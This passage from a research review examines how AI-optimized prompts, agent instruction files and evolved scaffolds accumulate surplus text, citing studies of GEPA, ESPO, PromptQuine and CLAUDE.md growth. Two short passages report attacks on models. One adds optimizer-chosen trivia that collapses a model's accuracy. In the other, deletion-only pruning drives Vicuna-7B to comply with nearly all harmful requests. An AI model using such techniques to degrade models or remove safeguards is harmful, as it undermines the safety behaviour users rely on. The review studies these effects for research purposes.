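3. For the same number of proposals, smaller validation sets should let in more worthless edits, unless lock-in cancels the effect.
4. Padding should not protect a prompt. Among prompts with equal scores, the revisions of long ones should fail at least as often as those of short ones. The defence theory predicts the opposite.
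5. Growth should slow down once a prompt passes every example, if the rewriter works from failures, because it has nothing left to fix. Langdon's trees kept growing for thousands of generations after reaching a perfect score.

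## Do prompt optimizers produce surplus text?

At least one widely used prompt optimizer, GEPA, writes longer prompts than it needs to achieve its scores. When researchers limited the length of its prompts, they were 38% shorter and did equally well on average. We can't identify the surplus lines in the longer prompts from this comparison, because GEPA developed the two sets separately. That requires ablation, which means removing parts of a finished prompt and retesting it, and few studies do this.

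### How GEPA writes a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimizer for systems that contain one or more prompts, such as one for writing search queries and another for summarising the results. It divides its examples into a feedback set, which the rewriting model can learn from, and a selection set, which that model never sees. Starting from a pool that contains only the original system, GEPA repeats these steps:

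1. Pick a system from the pool and choose one of its prompts to revise.
2. Run the system on three examples from the feedback set. A feedback function returns a score and written comments, such as a compiler error or a list of documents the system failed to find.
3. Give a language model the current prompt, the record of the three attempts and the comments, and have it write a new prompt.
4. Run the new version on the same three examples, and discard it unless its average score is higher.
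5. Score the surviving version on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the system with the highest average score on the selection set. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score on six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2.

A test on three examples is even weaker than the 30-example test in the earlier calculation, which already accepted many bad edits. The larger selection set is a better check, but a version that scores poorly on it stays in the pool and can still become a parent.

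GEPA chooses which prompts to revise by Pareto selection, which favors prompts that score best on some examples, even if their average is poor. Suppose prompt A solves examples 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only example 4, and prompt C solves examples 1 and 2. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every example and better on one. It then picks A three quarters of the time and B one quarter, in proportion to the number of examples on which each scores best. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this method gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts, while always revising the prompt with the best average gained 6.1.

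Pareto selection may also preserve surplus text. A rule that helps with one unusual example can keep a prompt like B in the pool, and B's descendants may inherit the rest of its text too.

GEPA also has an optional crossover step. If two lineages have revised different prompts in the same system, GEPA can combine the lineages by taking each revised prompt whole. This can't make any single prompt longer, so any growth in a prompt has to come from the rewriting model.

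### What GEPA's prompts contain

GEPA's standard instruction to the rewriting model encourages the prompt to grow. It tells the model to find every specialised fact about the task, however obscure, and write it into the new prompt.

Agrawal and colleagues print several versions of one prompt in full. The task, PUPA, is to rewrite a user's private question so that it hides the user's identity but still lets an outside model help. The starting prompt had 25 words and scored 82.3 on the selection set. The second printed version was already a long list of rules and scored 91.0. Two later versions scored 94.4 and 94.7, and the best-performing prompt had about 850 words.

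Some of the prompt's text looks surplus. One section forbids partly obscuring sensitive details, and "Common Pitfalls" repeats the rule. Another rule allows the names of public figures when the question requires them, then cancels the exception by telling the model to use generic descriptions instead. The prompt also lists three names, "Jonah Van Beijnen", "Makau" and "Yoda", as examples of what to replace. They appear to come from training questions, so a prompt meant to protect privacy may contain a real user's details.

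Not all of the text accumulates. One intermediate version mentions a course code, "HHV", which is missing from the next version Agrawal and colleagues print. They didn't delete individual rules and retest the prompt, so we can't tell whether the repeated rule or the three names had any effect.

The GEPA paper describes its prompts as compact, but it compares them with those of MIPROv2, an optimizer that also puts worked examples into the prompt, which take up a lot of space. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's. The paper reports the average inconsistently, as around 33% shorter in one place and less than 33% of the length in another. Either way, a prompt can be shorter than MIPROv2's and still contain many useless rules.

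### Shorter prompts from ESPO

*ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that GEPA suffers from "prompt bloat" and blames three features of its design. GEPA works from a few errors at a time, so it adds rules for individual errors before it has covered the patterns behind them. It has only one way of revising a prompt, and adds more rules when that doesn't work. It also selects prompts using a small set of examples, so a wordy prompt can win by luck.

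To illustrate the first problem, suppose a prompt produces 20 errors that fall into five patterns, and the rarest pattern accounts for two of them. Liu and colleagues calculate that an optimizer drawing three errors per round needs about 15 rounds to have a 95% chance of sampling every pattern. Their formula gives an upper bound. Ten rounds are enough if only one pattern is that rare, but the optimizer can still make many piecemeal additions in ten rounds.

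Their own optimizer, ESPO, has three phases:

1. **Diagnose.** ESPO collects every error the current prompt makes on the training examples, and a language model sorts them into three to seven patterns. For tweets, one pattern was that factual sports reports came out as positive because they contained words like "wins".
2. **Propose.** The model revises the prompt in four separate ways: fixing the causes of the errors, merging rules without adding length, softening or removing rules that apply too often, and adding facts from the failed examples. Two further rounds combine and refine the best candidates.
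3. **Select.** ESPO draws 20 random samples, with repeats, from 30 validation examples. It returns the prompt that comes first in the most samples, and the shorter one if there is a tie.

ESPO therefore favours short prompts in several places, although it has no explicit length penalty. In its removal step, a model selects which rules to cut and ESPO scores the revised prompt as a whole, so the step is not strictly an ablation.

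Liu and colleagues compared the optimizers on seven benchmarks, with 500 test questions each and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answering. They also ran a version of GEPA with a length limit and an instruction to write compactly. Each cell gives accuracy and prompt length in characters:

| Benchmark | GEPA | GEPA with length limit | ESPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet (sentiment) | 68.6%, 1,279 | 71.0%, 740 | 74.8%, 774 |
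| MMLU (multiple choice) | 89.6%, 1,163 | 89.4%, 663 | 94.5%, 766 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.8%, 660 | 96.6%, 660 | 96.8%, 660 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 44.0%, 2,845 | 39.8%, 751 | 44.8%, 1,008 |
| ScoNe (logical inference) | 85.0%, 1,948 | 86.8%, 1,171 | 89.4%, 1,124 |
| HoVer (fact checking) | 53.6%, 2,736 | 54.2%, 2,311 | 62.4%, 1,934 |
| PUPA (privacy) | 58.8%, 2,518 | 59.2%, 1,904 | 60.0%, 765 |
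| Average | 70.91%, 1,878 | 71.00%, 1,171 | 74.67%, 1,004 |

On average, ESPO's prompts were 47% shorter than GEPA's and scored 3.76 points higher. On GSM8K, however, both prompts had 660 characters and the same score, so there is no sign of bloat there. Liu and colleagues also treat HotpotQA and PUPA as ties, because the differences in accuracy are within the variation between runs.

GEPA's scores rose as its prompts grew, so most of the growth was not bloat in the sense used in genetic programming. The starting prompts averaged 214 characters and 31.1% accuracy. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose bad ones, with instructions to lean towards "negative" for tweets and to refuse to answer for PUPA. An optimizer had to replace these instructions before it could do well. When the researchers started from good prompts instead, ESPO still led by 75.9% to 71.1%. They write that GEPA's prompts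 kept growing in that experiment while accuracy stagnated, but they don't give the prompt lengths.

The version of GEPA with a length limit is better evidence of surplus than ESPO, which differs from GEPA in much more than length. Shortening the prompts didn't lower average accuracy, so the extra 700 characters in GEPA's ordinary prompts apparently weren't needed for these tests. Liu and colleagues present the shorter version as a failure because it didn't raise accuracy either. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, which may mean the limit removed something useful there, although with 500 questions a difference of that size could be chance.

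The limit in this experiment was supposed to be 1.2 times the length of the starting prompt, or 107 characters for HotpotQA, but the resulting prompt had 751. The limit can't have worked as described, and the instruction to write compactly may have caused most of the shortening.

Liu and colleagues added ESPO's three phases to GEPA one at a time. Each addition raised average accuracy by 1.5 to 2.3 points, but prompt length hardly changed, staying between 1,816 and 1,924 characters. Only the full combination reduced it to 1,004. It is therefore hard to attribute the bloat to any one of the three features. The new selection method, for example, shortened GEPA's prompts by only 3%. Noisy selection could still be a cause, because the new method resamples the same 30 examples, which adds no new information about which prompt is better.

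On some tasks, prompts differ too little in their results for even careful selection to be reliable. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the differences between system prompts were smaller than the random variation between a model's answers. In the same study, GEPA improved the model's results on an instruction-following benchmark but not on AIME. Rules that an optimizer keeps on a task like AIME may well have been kept by luck.

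ESPO also had higher average accuracy and shorter prompts with four other models, but shorter prompts didn't always score higher. With Qwen3 32B on HoVer, GEPA's prompt of 2,371 characters scored 58.2%, while ESPO's prompt of 346 characters scored 53.0%. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on PUPA, ESPO's prompt was longer than GEPA's and scored slightly lower.

These extra models add less evidence about length than they seem to. For the tweet, HotpotQA and ScoNe benchmarks, GEPA's prompts have exactly the same lengths for four of the five models, although Liu and colleagues write that they ran every optimizer from scratch each time. They may have reused some prompts, in which case the lengths would not be independent measurements.

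### Deleting text and measuring the effect

Wang and colleagues' PromptQuine, a search that only deletes text, tests for surplus more directly. It starts with identical copies of an ordinary prompt with one or more worked examples, such as a news article followed by its correct category. Each new variant is a copy of an existing one with one to four tokens (words or pieces of words) removed, and the search favours variants that score well on a small sample. At the end, it rescores the best prompts on a larger set of 200 examples.

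The results are often ungrammatical and hard to read, and the researchers call them "gibberish". They nevertheless work well. These are the averages on six classification tasks with the model Llama 3 8B, starting from a prompt with one worked example:

| Method | Accuracy | Text removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 69.6% | 0% |
| PromptQuine | 77.5% | 52.9% |
| Simple deletion from left to right | 74.8% | 60.2% |
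| LLMLingua, a compression tool | 68.1% | 30.0% |
| LLMLingua2, a later version | 55.7% | 71.2% |

The gain varied greatly between tasks. Pruning raised accuracy at classifying sentences as subjective or objective from 66.7% to 86.5%, but accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews rose only from 95.9% to 96.2%. Where the gain was large, the deleted text was worse than surplus because it had been lowering accuracy.

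Wang and colleagues report that neither human intuition nor existing methods for estimating each word's importance could reliably pick out the words that mattered. Pruned prompts usually kept the words that name the possible answers, and removing the answer part of the worked example usually hurt performance a lot. However, some pruned prompts for SNLI, a test of logical inference, worked better without that part.

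The researchers also got different prompts and accuracies when they tried deletions in different random orders. A prompt therefore has no fixed set of surplus words. Whether one word matters can depend on which others remain, as with rules 2 and 3 in the refund prompt. Small differences in layout and wording also had large effects. On SNLI, accuracy after pruning ranged from 60.8% to 75.1% across three templates.

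These experiments show that surplus text is hard to recognise by reading, but not that prompt optimizers create it, because people wrote the original prompts. The model was also fairly small, and larger models may be less sensitive to stray words, though they are not immune. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score so that it searched for additions that lowered accuracy without contradicting the task. It found trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition problems from 76% to 10%. In most cases the model ended its response with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of the answer. Few readers would have guessed that such trivia could do this, but ordinary leftover text is unlikely to be as damaging as text selected for harm.

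Pruning that deletes whatever the tests don't need would also delete a safety rule that the tests never exercise. Deletion alone can also produce harmful behaviour if the score rewards it. Wang and colleagues scored prompts by how often a model complied with harmful requests. For Vicuna-7B, an older open model, pruning the worked examples raised that rate from about 50% to 99%.

### Compression during the search

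An optimizer can also shorten its prompts as it goes. *No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called GRACE, which shows the rewriting model three successes and three failures so that the model can fix errors without discarding what already works. GRACE accepts a revision only if it improves the validation score. After five rejections in a row, GRACE asks the model to compress the current prompt by merging or removing redundant text and replacing narrow rules with more general ones, then continues from the compressed version.

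On 11 tasks in three groups, GRACE beat the best earlier optimizer in each group by an average of 4.7, 4.4 and 2.7 points. It tried at most 80 prompts per task, compared with about 300 for the other methods. These gains don't come from compression alone, because GRACE also changes how the model revises prompts.

To isolate the effect of compression, Shi and colleagues switched it off on TREC, a question-classification task. Prompts kept getting longer while scores stalled, which is bloat. More and more of the added text was specific to individual training examples. With compression on, scores at several points stayed level or improved right after the prompt got shorter. This comes closer to testing for surplus than ESPO's comparison does, because the shorter prompt comes directly from the longer one. But compression rewrites sentences as well as deleting them, so an unchanged score doesn't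 prove that any particular sentence was useless.

In one run, GRACE optimized a prompt for deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Three accepted revisions raised the score from 89.3% to 94.6%. GRACE rejected the next attempts, which added rules about opinions and conditional statements and scored lower. It then compressed the accepted prompt, removing its references to conditional clauses and presuppositions, and the score stayed at 94.6%. A later revision reached 96.4%.

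That later prompt mentions conditional statements again, so the advice that compression removed may not have been surplus. It is also hard to conclude much from the scores, which are consistent with a set of 56 examples, where 94.6% and 96.4% differ by one answer.

### Optimizing the optimizer's own prompt

The rewriting model's own instructions may also affect how much text accumulates. In most optimizers, a person writes these instructions once, but *SePO* (Tao, Wu and Wong, 2026) evolves them. The rewriting model first revises its own system prompt, and the search keeps versions that make it better at improving other prompts. The best version then stays fixed while the model optimizes a prompt for a particular task. This method averaged 76.4% accuracy across five benchmarks, compared with 71.9% for a hand-written prompt.

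Such a search could teach the rewriting model to avoid additions that lower scores, but it would do much less to discourage additions that don't affect them, including dormant ones. A tendency to make these additions could then affect every task prompt the model writes.

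## Why do agents' instruction files keep growing?

Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md tend to grow because their maintainers often add rules and seldom remove one on its own. The best-supported explanation so far is that people and agents forget why they added a rule and then hesitate to delete it. Most projects don't have a loop that scores each version of the file, so the growth there must come from editing habits rather than selection.

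### Who adds the rules

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 popular GitHub repositories and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in 26.3% of them. Both people and agents edit these files. Of the 106,279 commits (saved sets of changes) that touched one, 24.5% carried a coding agent's marker, such as a co-author line. The true share is probably higher, because not every tool adds a marker.

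Many additions are responses to an agent's mistakes. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 99 developers, and 78% said they change rules to correct an AI's errors, typically by adding a new prohibition instead of editing an existing rule. Liu and colleagues blamed the length of GEPA's prompts on the same habit of adding one rule per error. The changes seem to work at first. Cai and colleagues checked 160 rule changes against the projects' code and other files, and found that average compliance with the rule rose from 49% to 72% after the change.

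### Rule lifetimes in 1,867 repositories

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, split the instruction files of 1,867 repositories into single instructions and followed 247,694 of them through the commit history. The number of instructions in a file grew by an average of 226% over its lifetime, while the instructions themselves became only slightly longer. Excluding wholesale rewrites, the average commit added 4.7 more instructions than it removed.

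A minority of files account for much of this growth. The median file ended with only about 1.2 times as many instructions as it started with, and about a quarter of the repositories lost instructions. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* that 40.4% of the files they analysed had only one recorded modification. Steady growth is therefore typical mainly of files that people keep editing.

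About half of the instructions in Chakrabarti's data were still in place when the history ended:

| Fate of the instruction | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still present at the end | 122,424 | 49.4% |
| Removed in a wholesale rewrite | 84,233 | 34.0% |
| Removed in an ordinary edit | 40,355 | 16.3% |
| Moved to another file | 682 | 0.3% |

Instruction files start growing again after wholesale rewrites, which are commits that remove at least three quarters of a file's instructions. These rewrites account for 67.2% of all instruction disappearances. Among 52 files with enough history before and after a rewrite, the median file lost 73.1% of its instructions, then grew by 4.8% per commit, compared with 2.8% before. The rate is higher partly because the same number of new rules is a larger percentage of a shorter file. Some of the regrowth also brings back old rules. When maintainers added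 an instruction that restated a former one, a rewrite had removed the original in 60% of cases.

These figures show that rules accumulate, but not that the files are bloated, because the commit histories don't record whether agents worked better with the longer files.

Accumulation can also occur alongside heavy pruning. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tracked the built-in text that coding agents send to their models with each request. This text grew 7.8-fold in Codex and 2.3-fold in Claude Code, but shrank by almost a quarter in OpenCode. Across successive releases, the agents' developers added text segments totaling 306,176 characters and removed segments totaling 263,685. One release of Claude Code replaced 18 tool definitions with a single search tool, which cut the request from 77,601 to 20,380 characters.

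### A model of forgotten reasons

Adding a rule takes little effort, and the person or agent who adds it knows the reason. To delete an old rule safely, a maintainer has to know that nothing still depends on it. If they remember why the rule was added, they can check whether that reason still applies. Otherwise they have to experiment, and removing one rule at a time can give misleading results when two rules do the same job, as rules 2 and 3 do in the refund prompt. Testing every combination is impractical because the median file in Chakrabarti's data has 39 instructions, which gives about 550 billion possible subsets.

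Chakrabarti assumes that a maintainer deletes a rule only if the reason is still recoverable and the rule turns out to be unnecessary. If *a* is the rule's age, counted in commits to the file, then

chance of deletion at age *a* = *s* × e^(−*ba*).

Here *s* is the chance that the rule is unnecessary, and e^(−*ba*) is the chance that the reason is still recoverable. The fitted values are *s* = 0.072 and *b* = 0.222. The chance of recovering the reason therefore halves every 3.1 commits, and the rules' fates work out as follows:

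| Age in commits | Reason still recoverable | Chance of deletion at this age | Share of rules remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5.8% | 94% |
| 3 | 51% | 3.7% | 87% |
| 5 | 33% | 2.4% | 82% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.8% | 77% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.1% | 75% |

The last column levels off at 74.5%, the share of rules that maintainers never delete. If they add five rules per commit for 100 commits, about 370 of the 500 stay for good.

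The result depends on the chance of deletion falling as a rule ages. If the chance stayed at 3% per commit, roughly the value Chakrabarti gets when fitting a constant chance, deletions would rise in proportion to the file's length until they matched the 5 additions per commit. The file would then level off at 5 / 0.03, or about 167 rules. Under the forgetting model, only recent rules have much chance of being deleted, so deletions stop rising while additions continue.

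The calculation leaves out wholesale rewrites, which keep real files shorter. The 74.5% figure is also less certain than the decline it is based on. It comes from averaging decay rates that Chakrabarti estimated separately for each repository. When he pooled the data for all ages up to 50 commits, the decline was much gentler, equivalent to *b* = 0.043. With that rate and the same *s*, only about 19% of rules would stay permanently. The files would still grow without limit, but far more slowly.

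### Rival explanations

Other mechanisms could also make files grow. Chakrabarti compared what four of them predict with the deletion data:

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rules go out of date | Deletion becomes more likely with age | It becomes less likely |
| The project moves on to other concerns | Deletion becomes more likely with age | It becomes less likely |
| Fragile rules disappear early and sturdy ones remain | Deletion becomes less likely with age, along a particular curve | The curve fits poorly in the main analysis |
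| Maintainers spread a fixed effort over a longer file | The number of deletions stays level as the file grows | Doubling the file multiplies deletions by about 1.7 |

The first two explanations predict the opposite pattern, so they can't be the main cause. The fourth may contribute, because deletions rose more slowly than file length. But the chance of deletion still fell with age after Chakrabarti controlled for length.

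The evidence against the fragile-rules explanation is weaker. In the main analysis, its predicted curve fits worse than a constant chance of deletion. With a second estimation method, however, it scores 0.54, close to the forgetting curve's 0.66, where 1 is a perfect fit. Bad rules may become apparent within a few commits. Under this explanation, files could also grow without limit at the fitted values.

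Authors delete their own rules 1.33 times as often as other people delete them. This fits the forgetting model, because an author is more likely to remember why the rule was added. But people may also be reluctant to delete a colleague's work, which would produce the same difference.

Separate evidence suggests that maintainers do correct lines they can easily check. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, compared instruction files in 3,346 projects with the code. When a reference to a file or folder went stale, maintainers fixed it in 61% of cases, usually in the same commit that moved the code. Of the 184 rules about which parts of the code may depend on which, the code already broke 33 when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. Anyone can check a path without knowing why it is there, but deciding what to do about a broken rule requires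 knowing its purpose. Some of these rules may describe an architecture that the team still hopes to build.

This reasoning resembles how researchers test theories of bloat. Several of those theories predict growth, so researchers have to find another measurement for which the predictions differ, such as whether the parents of Langdon's broken trees were smaller than average. The forgetting model also partly resembles removal bias, since additions are safer than removals in both cases, but with instruction files a maintainer's fear of damage is enough to keep a rule in place.

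Genetic programming researchers could also switch off a suspected cause, as they did with selection. Nobody can rerun the history of public repositories with a cause removed, so Chakrabarti built an artificial setting where he controlled whether maintainers knew the reasons.

### An experiment with recorded reasons

The setting uses IFEval, a benchmark with requirements that a program can check, such as writing without commas. Chakrabarti hid each task's requirements and left only a vague description of the task. Each round then ran as follows:

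1. A language model wrote a response using the current list of instructions.
2. A program checked the response against two of the hidden requirements.
3. A second model, the maintainer, received the results, with a vague complaint for each failure, such as that the response had the wrong number of sentences.
4. The maintainer could add or delete instructions. It had no memory of earlier rounds.

In one version of the experiment, the maintainer also attached a comment to every instruction. The comment recorded the failure that led to the instruction, the maintainer's guess about the hidden requirement, the evidence that would refute it, and the guesses earlier maintainers had ruled out. Later maintainers could read the comments, but the model writing the responses couldn't.

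After 51 rounds on 184 tasks, the lists without comments averaged 6.6 instructions, an excess of 211.3% over IFEval's own instructions. The lists with comments averaged 2.2, an excess of only 1.4%. Both versions satisfied 44.0% of the hidden requirements, so the extra instructions were growth without measurable benefit, known in genetic programming as bloat. When the comments were generic and had no useful content, the excess was still 147.9%, so most of the reduction depended on what the comments recorded.

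This is much stronger evidence about cause than the field data, but the setting was very unlike a real project. Each task had only two or three requirements, which never changed. IFEval's own instructions satisfied 85.6% of the requirements, so the maintainers had failed to learn many of them even with comments. Much of the surplus may have been wrong guesses rather than rules that had once been useful.

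The reduction was smaller in shorter runs, where there was less surplus to prevent:

| Rounds | Tasks | Excess without comments | Excess with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | IFEval | 211.3% | 1.4% |
| 15 | IFEval | 56.0% | 12.7% |
| 6 | Real user requests | 38.5% | 14.5% |
| 6 | Coding conventions | 1.7% | −32.7% |

Chakrabarti measured the 15-round excess against a slightly shorter list that left out instructions the model followed without being told. In those runs, comments borrowed from unrelated tasks shortened the lists as much as genuine ones, but the responses then satisfied 5.1 percentage points fewer requirements. Even irrelevant comments may lead a maintainer to delete more or add less, while the right reasons help it keep the instructions that matter. The form of the comments also mattered. In a separate set of 15-round runs, free-form notes left an excess of 83.6%, almost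 the same as the 84.1% without comments.

Stronger models added more to the lists they maintained. After 15 rounds without comments, Claude Haiku 4.5's lists were 1.7 times as long as IFEval's own, Claude Sonnet 5's were 3.1 times as long, and those of Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the three, were 6.7 times as long. Opus's lists satisfied 45.3% of the requirements, compared with 40.9% for Haiku's. With comments, Opus's lists were shorter, but still about 3.2 times as long as IFEval's. The comparison comes from a single run per task, but it gives no reason to expect that better models will prune more on their own.

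It is unclear how often real instruction files record reasons. Chakrabarti searched for phrases such as "because" and "so that" and found them in only 0.9% of instructions. Zarzycki had a model read each rule in context and found that 74.0% gave no reason, so about a quarter did. A keyword search probably undercounts because it misses reasons that are worded differently or appear in a neighbouring sentence. Maintainers can leave notes in CLAUDE.md as HTML comments without lengthening what the model reads. According to a guide on the website Arantic, Claude Code strips these comments before adding the file to the model's context.

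### Does a longer file make agents worse?

Anthropic advises developers to keep each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines because agents follow longer files less reliably. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) found that 42 of 100 popular repositories had a file longer than that. In 62 of the 100, the file repeated rules that automatic code checkers already enforce.

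A controlled experiment did not find the predicted effect of file length on compliance. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions to test several features of instruction files. The file told the agent to begin every function with a particular comment, and the rest was ordinary project guidance. The agent complied in 60.0% of functions with a 25-line file, 65.2% with 100 lines, 67.7% with 250 and 64.0% with 500. These differences were not statistically significant, and a second analysis favoured there being no effect of length.

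The result covers one simple rule at the top of the file. Results might differ for a file with thousands of lines, or one with hundreds of demanding rules that compete with each other. The length comparison used only 200 of the sessions and had a 70% chance of detecting a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. A clearer effect appeared within sessions, where the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote.

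*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured whether instruction files help agents finish their work. Four coding agents attempted 300 tasks from well-known repositories and 138 from smaller ones where developers had written their own instruction files. Compared with no file, the success rate with files generated by a language model was 0.5 points lower on the first set and 2 points lower on the second. With the developers' files, it was 2.4 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant. The generated files increased costs by 20% on the first set and 23% on the second, and the developers' files increased them by up to 19%. Neither success nor cost clearly depended on the file's length.

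The extra cost apparently arose because the agents followed the instructions, running more tests and reading more files. When a file mentioned uv, a Python package manager, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. Gloaguen and colleagues also removed one section at a time from generated files and reran the tasks with GPT-5.2. On the smaller repositories, removing the section on testing cut the average cost from $0.47 to $0.37 but barely changed the success rate, which went from 68.1% to 66.7%. The section therefore had an effect that the success rate alone would not show.

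Some of the content was not useless but repeated other documentation. When the researchers deleted all other documentation from the smaller repositories, the generated files raised success by 2.7 points. The files may not always increase cost, since Lulla and colleagues found that AGENTS.md files reduced running time and output.

Cutting a file can have costs of its own. Chakrabarti compared different versions of 11 real instruction files on coding tasks, scoring each response against the instructions that the project's own rewrite had kept:

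| Version | Average number of instructions | Instructions satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project's rewrite | 111 | 42.1% |
| After the project's rewrite | 27 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by a model without comments | 105 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with reconstructed comments | 92 | 44.2% |

The responses followed the surviving instructions less often after the rewrite, even though the file was about a quarter of its original length. Part of this difference may come from the choice of tasks, because Chakrabarti kept only those on which the response produced with the original file had satisfied at least one instruction. The experiment covered 37 tasks and a single round of pruning, so it only weakly supports pruning with comments and can't show whether the deleted instructions mattered in rarer situations. Chakrabarti recommends keeping a person involved in deletions and excluding safety-relevant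 instructions from automatic pruning.

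## Do evolved scaffolds and programs carry unused parts?

Many agent scaffolds have parts they can lose without doing worse on a given set of tasks. In the most striking case, researchers switched off 24 of a scaffold's 27 removable parts and the agent did at least as well as before. There is less evidence about programs that language models evolve. These programs have grown only modestly in fairly short runs, and the largest study doesn't measure how much of their code does nothing.

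### Growth in evolved programs

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* provides the best evidence on growth. Its dataset, EvoTrace, records 121 runs in which a language model repeatedly rewrote a program and a search algorithm selected which versions to build on. The runs used five models and four search systems: OpenEvolve, EvoX, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA, which can evolve programs as well as prompts. Six of the 16 tasks were mathematical, such as packing circles, and ten came from programming contests. Each run lasted 100 rounds and typically produced about 100 programs.

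The researchers compared the best program so far in each run with the one that started it. By the end of the runs on mathematical tasks, the median best program was 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.70 times as many numeric constants. On the contest tasks, both ratios stayed near 1.0. The contest runs started from much longer programs, which the models mostly revised in place.

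This is tiny compared with the growth in Langdon's multiplexer runs. But Langdon's first run created about 2.7 million trees, while a run in EvoTrace created about 100 programs, most of which did not lead to the final best one. The chain of parents from the starting program to the final best one had a median of six steps on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest tasks, so useless code had only a few chances to be carried into the final program.

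Growth per step may therefore not be small. An increase of 33% over six steps is about 5% per step, and at that rate a program would be 11 times as long after 50 steps. This calculation is crude because it combines two separate medians and assumes growth never slows. The same calculation for the contest programs would give no change in length. Finding out which pattern holds would require runs with much longer lineages.

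### Deleted lines that come back

In the median run, about 30% of the lines the model added were lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs, and a deleted line typically came back after about five rounds.

In one example, the program had to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them was as large as possible. Its search used a "cooling rate", which controls how quickly random moves become rarer. One revision changed this rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988. A few rounds later the line with the old rate returned, then disappeared, then returned again.

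The 30% figure probably overstates exact repetition. The main text describes the repeated lines as identical to deleted ones, but according to an appendix, the count includes lines with a changed number and edits that affect only comments or spacing. Some exact matches may also be coincidences, since a line containing only a closing bracket can occur anywhere in a program.

This kind of repetition changes a program without making it longer. Gurkan and colleagues saw similar cycling without any selection. This is mildly reassuring about bloat, because the models delete a lot of code as well as adding it. But if a model removes a harmful line, a later revision can bring it back, just as old rules reappeared in instruction files after wholesale rewrites.

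### Is the added code useless?

EvoReplay, the software that accompanies the dataset, can remove parts of a program and run it again. That would be the right test for dead code, but the researchers report no ablation results. They label each edit by type, and one of the nine types is "pruning", the removal of a stage or feature. In their example, an edit deleted the final stage of a program for the triangle problem, and the score rose by 0.067. The edit also changed several numeric settings, so we can't tell whether the deleted stage had been useless, harmful or helpful.

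About two thirds of all edits had more than one label, meaning they made several kinds of change at once. This favors hitchhiking, in which a change that doesn't help is kept because it was made alongside one that does.

A separate experiment gives indirect evidence of surplus. The researchers took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and automatically tuned a few of their constants without changing the structure of the code. With only 24 trials per program, the tuned version matched or beat the final score of the whole run in 13 of 15 comparisons. In those 13 cases, the code added later in the run was not necessary for reaching that score. It may still have contributed to the final program's score, though, because new code can compensate for badly chosen constants. Deleting the later additions and rerunning the final program would test this.

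### Do evolved scaffolds help on new tasks?

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether additions to scaffolds are worthwhile. It objects that earlier studies measured improvement on the same benchmarks that guided the search, and that they didn't compare scaffold evolution with letting the agent try each task several times.

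They used three models and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The starting scaffold gave the agent only a command line. Each method got at most five attempts per task.

When the methods could use the benchmark's own tests, five independent attempts with the original scaffold solved 82.0% of tasks on average, while five rounds of scaffold evolution solved 79.0% at least once. On a single attempt, the evolved scaffold solved 69.7%, barely more than the original's 67.6%. Most of the apparent benefit of evolution therefore came from having more attempts.

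The researchers then evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks, chose the best version on another 10, and tested it on the remaining 34. The original and evolved scaffolds both averaged a 63.2% success rate. Since the original contained almost nothing, nearly everything in the evolved version was added during evolution, and these additions brought no measurable gain on new tasks. That fits the definition of bloat, but the test was small. With 34 tasks and two runs, one extra success raises the average by about 1.5 points, so an improvement of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed. The choice of scaffold also depended heavily on chance, because it was based on only 10 tasks.

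Wang and colleagues read the edits and found most of them sensible. The loop typically began by adding rules, such as telling the agent to produce its output files early. When rules stopped helping, it added code, including a reminder about the remaining turns and a check that stopped the agent from finishing before its output existed.

In a variant where each task had its own scaffold, many edits stored the fix for that task. One was an instruction to install version 8.16.1 of the proof assistant Coq. That helped on its own task, but in a scaffold shared by many tasks it would be unnecessary for almost all of them, and wrong for a project that needed another version. Wang and colleagues suspect that the growing prompt also cancelled out some of the gains, but they didn't test this by removing text.

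Some evolved scaffolds improve results on new tasks. *Raven* (2026) describes experiments with another method, HarnessBank, which improved a fixed Qwen model's results on unseen tasks from all seven benchmarks. Six of the gains met the method's statistical criterion. HarnessBank screens each edit by checking that it ran and comparing results with and without it. Checking that an edit ran should help keep out dead code. This could explain the better results, but so could the choice of model and tasks.

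### Tools, skills and notes in long games

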